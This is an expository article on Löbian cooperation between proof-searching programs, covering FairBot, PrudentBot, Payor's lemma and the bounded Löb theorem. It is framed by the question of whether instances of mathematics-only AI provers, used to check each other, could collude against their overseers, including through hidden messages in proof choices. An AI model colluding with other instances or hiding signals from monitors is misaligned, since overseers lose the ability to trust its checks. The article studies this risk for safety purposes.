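# Löbian cooperation between proof-searching programs, and whether mathematics-only AI provers could coordinate unintentionally

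## Why anyone asks whether mathematical provers could coordinate

Löbian cooperation is mutual cooperation between computer programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour and act on what they prove. It is named after Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. The theorem implies that two suitably written programs will cooperate without exchanging messages. The subject is part of open-source game theory, which studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's code.

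AI safety researchers have two reasons to care about Löbian cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents proof-searching programs as a model of how AI systems might reach good agreements where classical game theory predicts failure. Levine also warns that AI systems able to read each other could collude against the people they act for, in ways those people could not detect. That warning bears on one of the more cautious plans for powerful AI, which is to build it but let it do only mathematics.

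### An AI that knows nothing about people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls a plan of this sort STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a neural network computes) to make sure that the model's computation concerns only those problems. The hope is that a system with no model of human beings would be much worse at tricking them.

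Hubinger took the case for building AI without models of people from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and engineers inspect the design before it is built. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the inspectors, whether or not it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test from past papers instead of the textbook; the higher the score, the weaker it is as evidence of what the student knows. A psychological model of people would also help a system find the loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think theorem proving is one of the tasks that could be specified without reference to people, though they add that even a puzzle carries a little information about whoever set it.

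STEM AI was also meant to address mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training favours whatever internal objective gives good results on the training problems, so that objective may differ from the one the developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined the term, illustrates this gap with an agent that learns to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door.

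Hubinger thought the sandbox alone would not make STEM AIs safe. He expected that, in the limit of training, the best ones would have goals that put them at odds with people, so the plan depends on preventing such goals from forming in practice. A model that works only on technical problems could also build a second model that works on other things. He proposed either preventing mesa-optimizers altogether or making sure that any that arise are myopic, meaning that they choose each output by a fixed standard rather than by its consequences. He argued that either should be easier if the model doesn't have to represent people, because a model that has to represent agents is more likely to become one. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a similar effect but thought it would be small.

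Not all later proposals keep the ban on human material. For example, LawZero, a research organisation, wants to train a "Scientist AI" that learns from human text and predicts events but has no incentive to influence them.

### Mathematics has agents of its own

Human beings are only an example in Hubinger's argument about agents, and removing them from the training data would still leave agents in it. Game theory is about players who choose actions based on what they expect others to choose, and logic includes the study of programs that prove things about programs. A prover is an AI system that searches for a proof of a given mathematical statement, and a mathematics-only prover is one that its developers train and use only on mathematics. Someone could give such a prover an ordinary mathematical problem about two programs trying to predict each other. Levine lists logic and game theory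 first among the fields where mathematicians could help, and one of the open problems in the survey is how long the proofs must be before two such programs cooperate.

AI systems already work on this material. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics about programs that reason about each other. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Claude is a general-purpose model trained on a great deal of text about people, but the theorems don't require knowledge of people, and a mathematics-only prover could work on them too.

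The other half of the difficulty is that people seldom run just one copy of a system. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* describes a recent feat that reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents working together. An instance is one running copy of a system, and several instances may share the same code and the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The overseers are the people who run the instances and decide what each is for. Overseers who have a second instance can use it to check the first, which is an obvious use for it.

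### What a computer can check, and what it leaves over

Much of that checking needs no second AI. A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is a proof system, and this line is in essence a proof in it that 1 + 1 = 2, with S(n) standing for "the number after n":

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2

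Apart from changes of notation, every step uses one of the axioms x + S(y) = S(x + y) and x + 0 = x. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a string of symbols and reports whether the string is a valid proof of the statement. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) turns a checker into a prover by brute force, running the checker on every string up to some length in alphabetical order. The statement can be about a program as well as a number, because a program's text can be encoded in arithmetic. For example, DefectBot is a program that ignores its input and outputs the letter D, so "DefectBot always returns D" is a statement about a program that has an easy proof.

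Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write their results in Lean, a language whose built-in checker rejects bad proofs, so they did not have to trust the agents. But *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, points out that Lean checks the formal proof only against the formal theorem, not against the theorem as a mathematician stated it in words. Code that passes may therefore prove the wrong theorem. Someone has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should, and if the overseers give that job to another instance of the same model, its judgment is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first instance's. The same is true of debate, another of the 11 proposals in Hubinger's overview, in which a model argues against a copy of itself in front of a human judge.

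Unintended coordination is a failure of independence in which instances settle on a joint pattern of outputs that their overseers did not ask for and would not want. The instances need not want anything themselves. Duclaux and colleagues use the narrower term "collusion" for agents that coordinate on an outcome that is good by their own preferences but contrary to the purpose of the arrangement. They observe that when each agent is tempted to report the other, the agents are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which collusion is what game theorists call mutual cooperation.

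### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each pair below gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Player 1 defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it dominates, and the same reasoning holds for player 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

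If two instances are supposed to report each other's mistakes, they cooperate by keeping quiet and defect by reporting. Their overseers hope both will defect, so the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, which economists usually lament, is a safeguard here.

### Players that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) asked what happens when players let programs choose their moves. He built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two programmers each submit a program, and the computer gives each program the other's text, runs both, and uses their outputs as the moves. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use, and each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. In this setup, every program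 has to finish with a move. The usual alternative, stated in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), is to count a program that never halts as defecting.

The payoffs have not changed, but the argument for defection fails because it depends on the other player's move staying fixed when one's own changes. Here, a programmer who replaces a cooperative program with one that defects also changes the text that the other program reads, and the other program may respond. The programmers are now playing a larger game in which the moves are programs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in that game such that neither programmer gains by submitting a different one.

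The simplest cooperative example is this program, where `my_code` stands for the program's own text:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Howard and McAfee each described a program of this kind before Tennenholtz did. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* because it cooperates only with a clique of copies of itself. A program can contain its own text without paradox, since programmers have long known how to write programs that print themselves.

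If both programmers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs return C, and each programmer gets 2. If one programmer submits any other program instead, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and returns D, so the programmer who switched gets 0 if the new program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Neither programmer gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates back.

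Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1 from an opponent that always defects. So the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not show that anyone will reach it. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure against the worst the others might do. With so many possible outcomes, the programmers need a way to settle on the same one, and with CliqueBot that means agreeing on every character of the program.

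The comparison is so strict that the two programs stop cooperating if one programmer adds a comment, such as `# strangers`, to the fourth line. The computer skips comments, but the original program compares the commented text with its own, finds a difference and returns D. The commented program does the same, so each earns 1 instead of 2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls such equilibria "extremely fragile". A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other texts to accept, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone must then decide in advance which ones belong on it.

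That nearly rules out CliqueBot's kind of cooperation between provers, but not every kind. Instances of one system are an exception, since they may share exactly the same weights. But an instance would need to read both its own weights and the other's to compare them, and Duclaux and colleagues note that in most practical settings agents have only partial access to each other. They may know little more than that they come from the same model family.

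### Messages, copies and reasoning

Instances coordinate by messages when one puts information into an output that another reads and acts on. A prover could in principle do this through an arbitrary choice in a proof, such as variable names. Overseers at least know to check the outputs for such messages, and they can close the channel.

Two programs can coordinate by being identical, either because they run the same computation and so give the same output, or because each has checked that the other is an exact copy. In the first case, neither program needs to read the other's code. Barasz and colleagues quote Howard's account of an argument from the 1960s, which compares two rational players to two good students who are given the same sum and must reach the same answer. If both players must choose alike, the only possible payoffs are 2 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, so both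 should cooperate. People dispute whether this argument is sound for human players, but two instances with the same weights, the same input and no randomness do produce identical output. This is less help when one instance writes a proof and the other criticises it, because their inputs differ.

Two instances can coordinate by reasoning about each other, without exchanging messages or being copies of each other. One instance works out what the other will do from a description of it, and its own output depends on the answer. It could simulate the other or, like FairBot, prove a theorem about it. FairBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code is written quite differently, so adding a comment to one of them doesn't prevent cooperation.

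But FairBot acts on its proofs because its author gave it a rule for doing so. A prover can prove every theorem about FairBot without having such a rule itself. The question is therefore whether several instances of a mathematics-only prover could coordinate unintentionally by reasoning about each other, without exchanging messages or relying on being exact copies.

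## Theorems for programs with unlimited proof search

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it proves that the other does. Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs they need exist. If they predicted each other by simulation instead, they would get stuck, because each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. A proof avoids this by establishing what a program does without running it.

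### Löb's theorem and its proof

For any statement p, □p (read "box p") means that p has a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), unless another proof system is named. Since a proof is a string of symbols and arithmetic can encode strings as numbers, □p is itself a statement about whole numbers, and the proof system can prove things about it. The symbol → means "implies", ↔ means "is equivalent to", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

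By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. The same holds for any proof system that includes PA, with □ standing for provability in that system.

The proof uses three rules for the box:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves p, then PA proves □p. A computer can check the proof of p, and PA can reproduce the check.
- **Distribution:** PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Anyone who has a proof of p → q and a proof of p can join them into a proof of q.
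- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □p → □□p. This is necessitation stated inside PA, so it also covers statements whose proofs are only supposed to exist.

None of them amounts to p → □p, which fails in general because a statement can be true without having a proof.

The proof also needs a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then p". PA contains such a sentence for every p, by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own text. In symbols, PA proves L ↔ (□L → p). Now suppose that PA proves □p → p. Then PA proves each of these lines:

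1. L → (□L → p), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □L → □(□L → p), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □L → (□□L → □p), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
5. □L → □p, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □p → p, by assumption.
7. □L → p, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. p, from lines 7 and 9.

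By the theorem, PA proves □p → p only for the statements p that it also proves. This surprises people because □p → p seems to express only confidence in PA's own proofs. For example, let p be "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". Anyone who trusts PA will agree that if PA proves p, then p is true, and will agree to the same conditional for every other statement, true or false.

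If p is the false statement 0 = 1, then □p → p means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it explains much of what the programs below can and can't do.

The proof is also uncomfortably close to Curry's paradox, which starts from a sentence that means "if this sentence is true, then p" and derives p, whatever p is. A letter in Inference discusses the philosopher Graham Priest's observation that logicians derive the two results in almost the same way, yet call one a theorem and the other a paradox. Priest and the letter's writer think that both derivations should fail, which would mean giving up some step of ordinary logic. Most logicians have a less drastic answer, which is that the step from "p is true" to p holds automatically, whereas the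 step from □p to p is an extra assumption, made on line 6, that can seldom be proved in PA.

### FairBot against itself

FairBot grants it by design. Here is the program in outline:

```
def FairBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) returns C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

No computer could run this version, because the search never ends when there is no proof. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore let their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof (*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, 2014). They regard the unlimited power as a simplification and say that versions with limited search exist.

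Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If F has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this conditional, written □F → F, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves F, so the two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found this result in an unpublished draft, which Barasz and colleagues credit.

F is equivalent to □F, so it is a Henkin sentence, one that asserts its own provability. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) points out that the paper containing Löb's theorem also shows that such sentences are provable.

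The Löbian argument that two FairBots cooperate has no counterpart for defection, although *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes mutual defection as a circle of suspicion that looks just as consistent: each player defects because the other might. A Löbian argument for defection would require PA to prove □¬F → ¬F, which says that if PA proves that FairBot defects, then FairBot defects. If PA does prove that FairBot defects, FairBot will defect unless PA also proves that it cooperates, which would make PA inconsistent. PA can't exclude that possibility, so it can't prove the conditional. The two cases differ because FairBot cooperates when there is a proof and defects when there is none. One can show that a proof exists by producing it, but showing that none exists requires knowing that the system is consistent.

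### Two FairBots by different authors

The short proof treats the two players as one program, which hides how the cooperation works. Suppose instead that two people write FairBots separately. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot₁ cooperates if there is a proof of B. From the two programs' texts, then, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. The rest is short:

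1. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two conditionals.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

The argument would work equally well if A were "program 1 prints 7" and B were "program 2 prints 9", as long as PA proved the same two conditionals. It doesn't depend on the Prisoner's Dilemma or its payoffs. Nor does it use the instruction to defect when there is no proof, which protects FairBot from other opponents.

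The argument also does not depend on how the programs are written. One FairBot could be in Python and the other in Lisp, or they could encode statements as numbers differently, and each would still satisfy its conditional. CliqueBot would defect in all these cases because it compares texts.

The two FairBots may even search for proofs in different systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that there is a system S in which Löb's theorem holds, that S can prove the facts the argument uses, and that both programs' systems prove every theorem of S. The box can then stand for proof in S. If S proves A, then FairBot₂'s system also proves A, so FairBot₂ cooperates. Likewise, if S proves B, FairBot₁ cooperates. These two implications form the same circle as before.

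The two programs can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other. Suppose one FairBot uses PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. Both systems include PA, so PA can serve as S and the programs cooperate.

### When FairBot is safe

FairBot cooperates only when its proof system proves that the opponent cooperates. If the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a defector and so is unexploitable. Two FairBots get 2 each, and a programmer who replaced one of them could do better only if the new program defected while the remaining FairBot cooperated. Since that can't happen, two FairBots form a program equilibrium. As LaVictoire and colleagues stress, the two programmers don't have to arrange anything beforehand.

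Soundness matters more for avoiding exploitation than for cooperation. The FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent cooperates with an ordinary FairBot, but an opponent can exploit its false axiom. For example, a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 will defect, but the FairBot with the false axiom proves that it cooperates, cooperates in return, and gets 0.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues caution against seeing this as a virtue, because the opponent in such a game need not deserve consideration. Their example is the common cold. Someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but it is very unlikely to, whatever the host does. Formally, this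 can be a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

Their improved program is PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot, the program that always defects:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) returns C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) returns D":
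        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CooperateBot fails the added test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. PrudentBot can't be exploited, for the same reason as FairBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Proving that no such proof exists therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do but PA+1 has as an axiom. PA can then verify PA+1's proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This reduces the match between PrudentBot and FairBot to the same circle as before, in which each cooperates if there is a proof that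 the other does.

PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Barasz and colleagues note that a PrudentBot using a higher system for the DefectBot test would cooperate with more programs and be no less safe.

A program of this kind needs a test against a third program. Suppose that a program X looks only at what PA proves about how the opponent plays against X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, because FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too, so X can't tell the two opponents apart and cooperates with both.

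### Working out a match level by level

Barasz and colleagues call these programs modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements about its opponent's play are provable. These statements concern how the opponent plays against the agent itself and against certain simpler modal agents. A formula can express this dependence, with □ meaning "it is provable that". If A means "FairBot cooperates" and B means "its opponent cooperates", FairBot's formula is A ↔ □B. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently when their texts differ, even if they always behave the same way.

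When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other like a pair of simultaneous equations. These equations have exactly one solution because every mention of a player's move is inside a box. Without that condition, there could be several solutions or none. A Kripke model gives a simple way to find the solution.

The model is an endless row of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with every statement true or false at each level. □p is true at a level exactly when p is true at all *lower* levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □p is true there for every p, even 0 = 1. Level 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA is in fact consistent, but it can't prove that it is.

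PA proves exactly the statements about modal agents' moves that are true at every level. PA+1 proves those that are true from level 1 onwards, PA+2 those that are true from level 2 onwards, and so on. A program's actual move is the one it makes at all sufficiently high levels. Because a move at one level depends only on lower levels, one can work out the moves in order, starting from level 0.

When FairBot plays FairBot, both cooperate at level 0 because every boxed statement is true there. At level 1, both cooperate again because they cooperate at level 0, the only lower level. The same reasoning shows that they cooperate at every later level, so PA proves that they cooperate, in agreement with Löb's theorem.

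**FairBot against DefectBot.** DefectBot defects at every level. FairBot cooperates at level 0, where every statement has a proof, including the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. From level 1 on, FairBot defects, because DefectBot's defection at level 0 means that its cooperation is no longer provable. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, but PA does not, because FairBot cooperates at level 0.

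**PrudentBot against itself.** PrudentBot's row against DefectBot runs C, D, D, D and so on, for the same reason as FairBot's. When two PrudentBots play each other, both cooperate at level 0. To cooperate at any later level, each needs the other to cooperate at all lower levels and to defect against DefectBot at all lower levels from level 1 upwards. The second condition starts at level 1 because its test uses PA+1. Both conditions always hold, so the row is C throughout.

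If PrudentBot used plain PA for the second test, level 0 would count as well. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so from level 1 on each would fail the other's test and both would defect.

The table gives the moves of the program named first in each match.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
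| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against itself, with PA in both tests | C | D | D | D | D |

This calculation takes a few lines, even though the programs search for proofs without limit. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does such calculations efficiently for any two agents given as formulas. Someone who knows both formulas can therefore predict the result of a match without searching for proofs.

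The levels also show that PrudentBot's cooperation can depend on which proof system its opponent uses. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA is just as fair, and its proof system is just as sound, but PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with the ordinary FairBot. PrudentBot's test requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot from level 1 onwards. The PA+1 FairBot's row against DefectBot runs C, C, D, D, because its condition ignores level 0 and so does not fail until level 2. A discussion under *Is there only one FairBot* (2026) gives this example. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) makes the more general complaint that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on the exact strength of the participants' proof systems when it intuitively shouldn't matter. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems differ, but more discriminating programs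 may not.

### Payor's lemma

A shorter route to cooperation avoids the sentence L. It goes through a lemma by James Payor, which Andrew Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). The lemma is this: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Under that assumption, PA proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any statement x, since if x holds then it holds whether or not it has a proof.
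2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4. Payor's proof derives x without Löb's theorem by using the assumption on line 3 a second time.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma in ordinary words. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. Assume that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. Then, by the lemma, it cooperates.

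Critch's theorem applies this to a group of three programs, which may use three different extensions of PA. Each program cooperates if its own system proves that the group is trustworthy. The group verifies a statement when all three systems prove it. The lemma then shows that all three programs cooperate. Three FairBots would also cooperate if each cooperates when it proves that both of the others do. PA then proves that if there is a proof that all three cooperate, they do, so Löb's theorem gives cooperation just as it does for two.

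Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the new proof, compared with about 18 for one that uses Löb's theorem. The longer count includes proving Löb's theorem from scratch, so a program that already has the theorem saves less. Payor's lemma also doesn't require internal necessitation.

For two players, Payor's idea gives a program that cooperates if PA proves "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", or in symbols, A ↔ □(□A → B). *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes this rule in terms of betrayal. A player betrays another by defecting when there is a proof that the other cooperates, and a fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. Suppose two fair players meet and there is a proof that the first cooperates. Then there is a proof that the first does not betray the second, since betraying requires defecting.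 So the second cooperates. This shows that the second never betrays the first. The first can prove all this from the second's code, so it cooperates, and for the same reason, so does the second.

The argument from Payor's lemma is more natural than the one through L, but *Is there only one FairBot* shows that Payor's rule is equivalent to FairBot's, so programs with either rule make the same moves against every opponent. Proving the equivalence requires Löb's theorem. With unlimited proof search, then, the lemma gives a simpler explanation of the already known cooperation between two FairBots.

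The lemma may add more where Löb's theorem fails. Suppose the box means "has a probability above some fixed threshold" instead of "has a proof". Demski argues that Löb's theorem can't carry over, because people can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), however, Demski proves Payor's lemma for this box, using necessitation and a weakened form of distribution. The two rules for FairBot are equivalent because of Löb's theorem, so they may not be equivalent here, and then it could matter which one a program follows.

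### What the theorems assume

**Each program has the other's code.** The circle works only if PA proves □A → B and □B → A; their truth alone is not enough. PA proves them from the two programs' code, so the argument does not apply if a FairBot knows only that its opponent is probably a FairBot. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their setup. They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to their own question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

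**The search for proofs has no limit.** The box means that a proof exists, however long, and FairBot always finds a proof if there is one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that real systems have limited memory and processing speed, and introduces a version of the theorem for programs with a limited proof search.

**A built-in rule turns a proof into an action.** The conditional □B → A is FairBot's instruction in symbols. An ordinary prover's much narrower rule is to output a proof of the statement it was given once it finds one. Even if it proves that another program will leave an error unreported, Löb's theorem does not make it do the same.

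## Theorems for programs with limited proof search

A practical FairBot has to stop searching eventually. FairBot(k) is FairBot with a proof budget of k, meaning it only considers proofs of at most k characters in a proof system S. It always halts, because there are only finitely many strings of that length or shorter. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". FairBot(5) defects against everyone, even CooperateBot, because no proof that an opponent cooperates fits into 5 characters. With a larger budget, FairBot(k) finds the easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and cooperates with it. It is much less obvious how FairBot(k) plays against itself.

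People disagreed about this before there was a proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 announcement, *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents*, mentions readers who doubted that all the results for unlimited search would carry over to finite computations. Others told Andrew Critch that they expected limited programs to cooperate as well. Critch recalls in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that none of them had a satisfactory proof, which was a little suspicious, since some things are hard to write up because they are false. Those who expected cooperation were right, provided that k is large enough.

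### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over directly

Let F be the statement that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself. Löb's theorem requires □F → F, where □F means that F has a proof of any length. FairBot(k)'s code supports only the weaker claim □ₖF → F, where □ₖF means that F has a proof of at most k characters. The program stops before reaching any longer proof.

Replacing □ with □ₖ throughout the proof of Löb's theorem fails because the rules for the box make proofs longer. Necessitation turns a proof of p into a proof that p is provable, and the new proof has to describe the old one and check it line by line. Distribution joins two proofs into one that is slightly longer than the two combined. So even if the sentence L in that argument has a proof of k characters, the resulting proof of p is longer than k characters, and the assumption □ₖp → p doesn't apply to it.

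Raising the budget to make room also changes the statement to be proved, because the budget k is part of FairBot(k)'s code and any proof about the program has to mention it. A larger budget is therefore not a simple remedy. Critch writes that without this complication, a fairly quick proof could have come from Pavel Pudlák's earlier results on the lengths of consistency proofs.

Writing down k can by itself exceed the limit on proof length. Peano Arithmetic in its simplest notation writes 2 as S(S(0)), so the number k takes more than k characters, and no statement containing k has a proof within the limit. Critch and colleagues therefore assume a proof system that can write k in about log k characters, as binary notation does (logarithms here are to base 2). They also assume that the system can describe any computable function, that it allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof, and that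 there is a constant e* such that, for any proof of n characters, another proof of at most e* × n characters establishes that the first one is valid.

Any extension of Peano Arithmetic with these properties works. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific one so that Lean could check the results. Its language includes 1, + and ×, which are enough to build the number k in about log k doublings.

### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

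Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of lengths. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", and let f be an increasing computable function. □[f(k)] means "has a proof of at most f(k) characters". The theorem has two conditions:

- S proves that □[f(k)]p[k] → p[k] for every k above some number k₁.
- f(k) outgrows log k. This means that for every constant c, f(k) is greater than c × log k once k is large enough.

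If both hold, there is a number k₂ such that S proves "for every k above k₂, p[k]".

The theorem is "parametric" because k is a variable. S must prove the first condition for all k at once, and a single proof then gives the conclusion for all large k. The functions k, √k and (log k)² all outgrow log k, but 1000 × log k does not.

Without the second condition, the theorem would let S prove that k ≠ k. To see why, let p[k] be "k ≠ k", and let f(k) be a tenth of log k. Any proof of p[k] ends with p[k], which spells out k and is therefore longer than f(k). S can verify this, so S proves that p[k] has no proof within the budget, and the conditional □[f(k)]p[k] → p[k] holds trivially. The same example shows that the definition printed in Critch and colleagues' 2022 paper is too weak, since it requires f(k) to exceed c × log k for only one positive c.

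This form of the growth condition assumes that checking a proof takes few characters. The general theorem, in Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (*Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019), allows the number of characters needed to check a proof of n characters to be any increasing computable function e(n). Then f(k) must outgrow e(c × log k) for every c. If checking took n² characters, for example, f(k) would have to outgrow (log k)². FairBot(k), for which f(k) is k, would still meet this condition, because k outgrows every power of log k. Duclaux and colleagues' version of the theorem assumes only that the number of characters needed for checking is polynomial in n.

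### The proof, with its costs

The proof follows the one for unlimited search, with a smaller budget g(k) for the sentence L. Choose g(k) so that it outgrows log k and f(k) outgrows it in turn. If f(k) is k, for example, g(k) can be √k. Below, c stands for a constant that may differ from line to line. S proves each of these lines for all sufficiently large k:

1. **L[k] ↔ (□[g(k)]L[k] → p[k]).** The sentence L[k] means "if I have a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]". S proves this line once, with k as a variable. Applying it to a particular k costs about c × log k characters, mostly for writing k.
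2. **□[g(k)]L[k] → □[f(k)]p[k].** Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Copying it out costs g(k). Proving that it is a valid proof costs up to e* × g(k). Together with line 1, these two pieces prove p[k]. The total is about (1 + e*) × g(k) + c × log k, which is less than f(k) for large k because f outgrows both terms.
3. **□[g(k)]L[k] → p[k].** This follows from line 2 and the theorem's first condition.
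4. **L[k].** By line 1, L[k] is equivalent to line 3. The proof so far treats k as a variable, so it has some fixed length N, however large k may be.
5. **□[g(k)]L[k].** To get a proof of L[k] for a particular k, take the proof of line 4 and put in that k. This costs N + c × log k characters, which is less than g(k) for large k.
6. **p[k].** This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Line 5 requires g(k) to be large enough to hold a proof of L[k], while line 2 requires it to be small enough that checking such a proof fits within f(k). Both conditions can be met only if f(k) grows faster than log k. All these length comparisons hold from the threshold k₂ onward.

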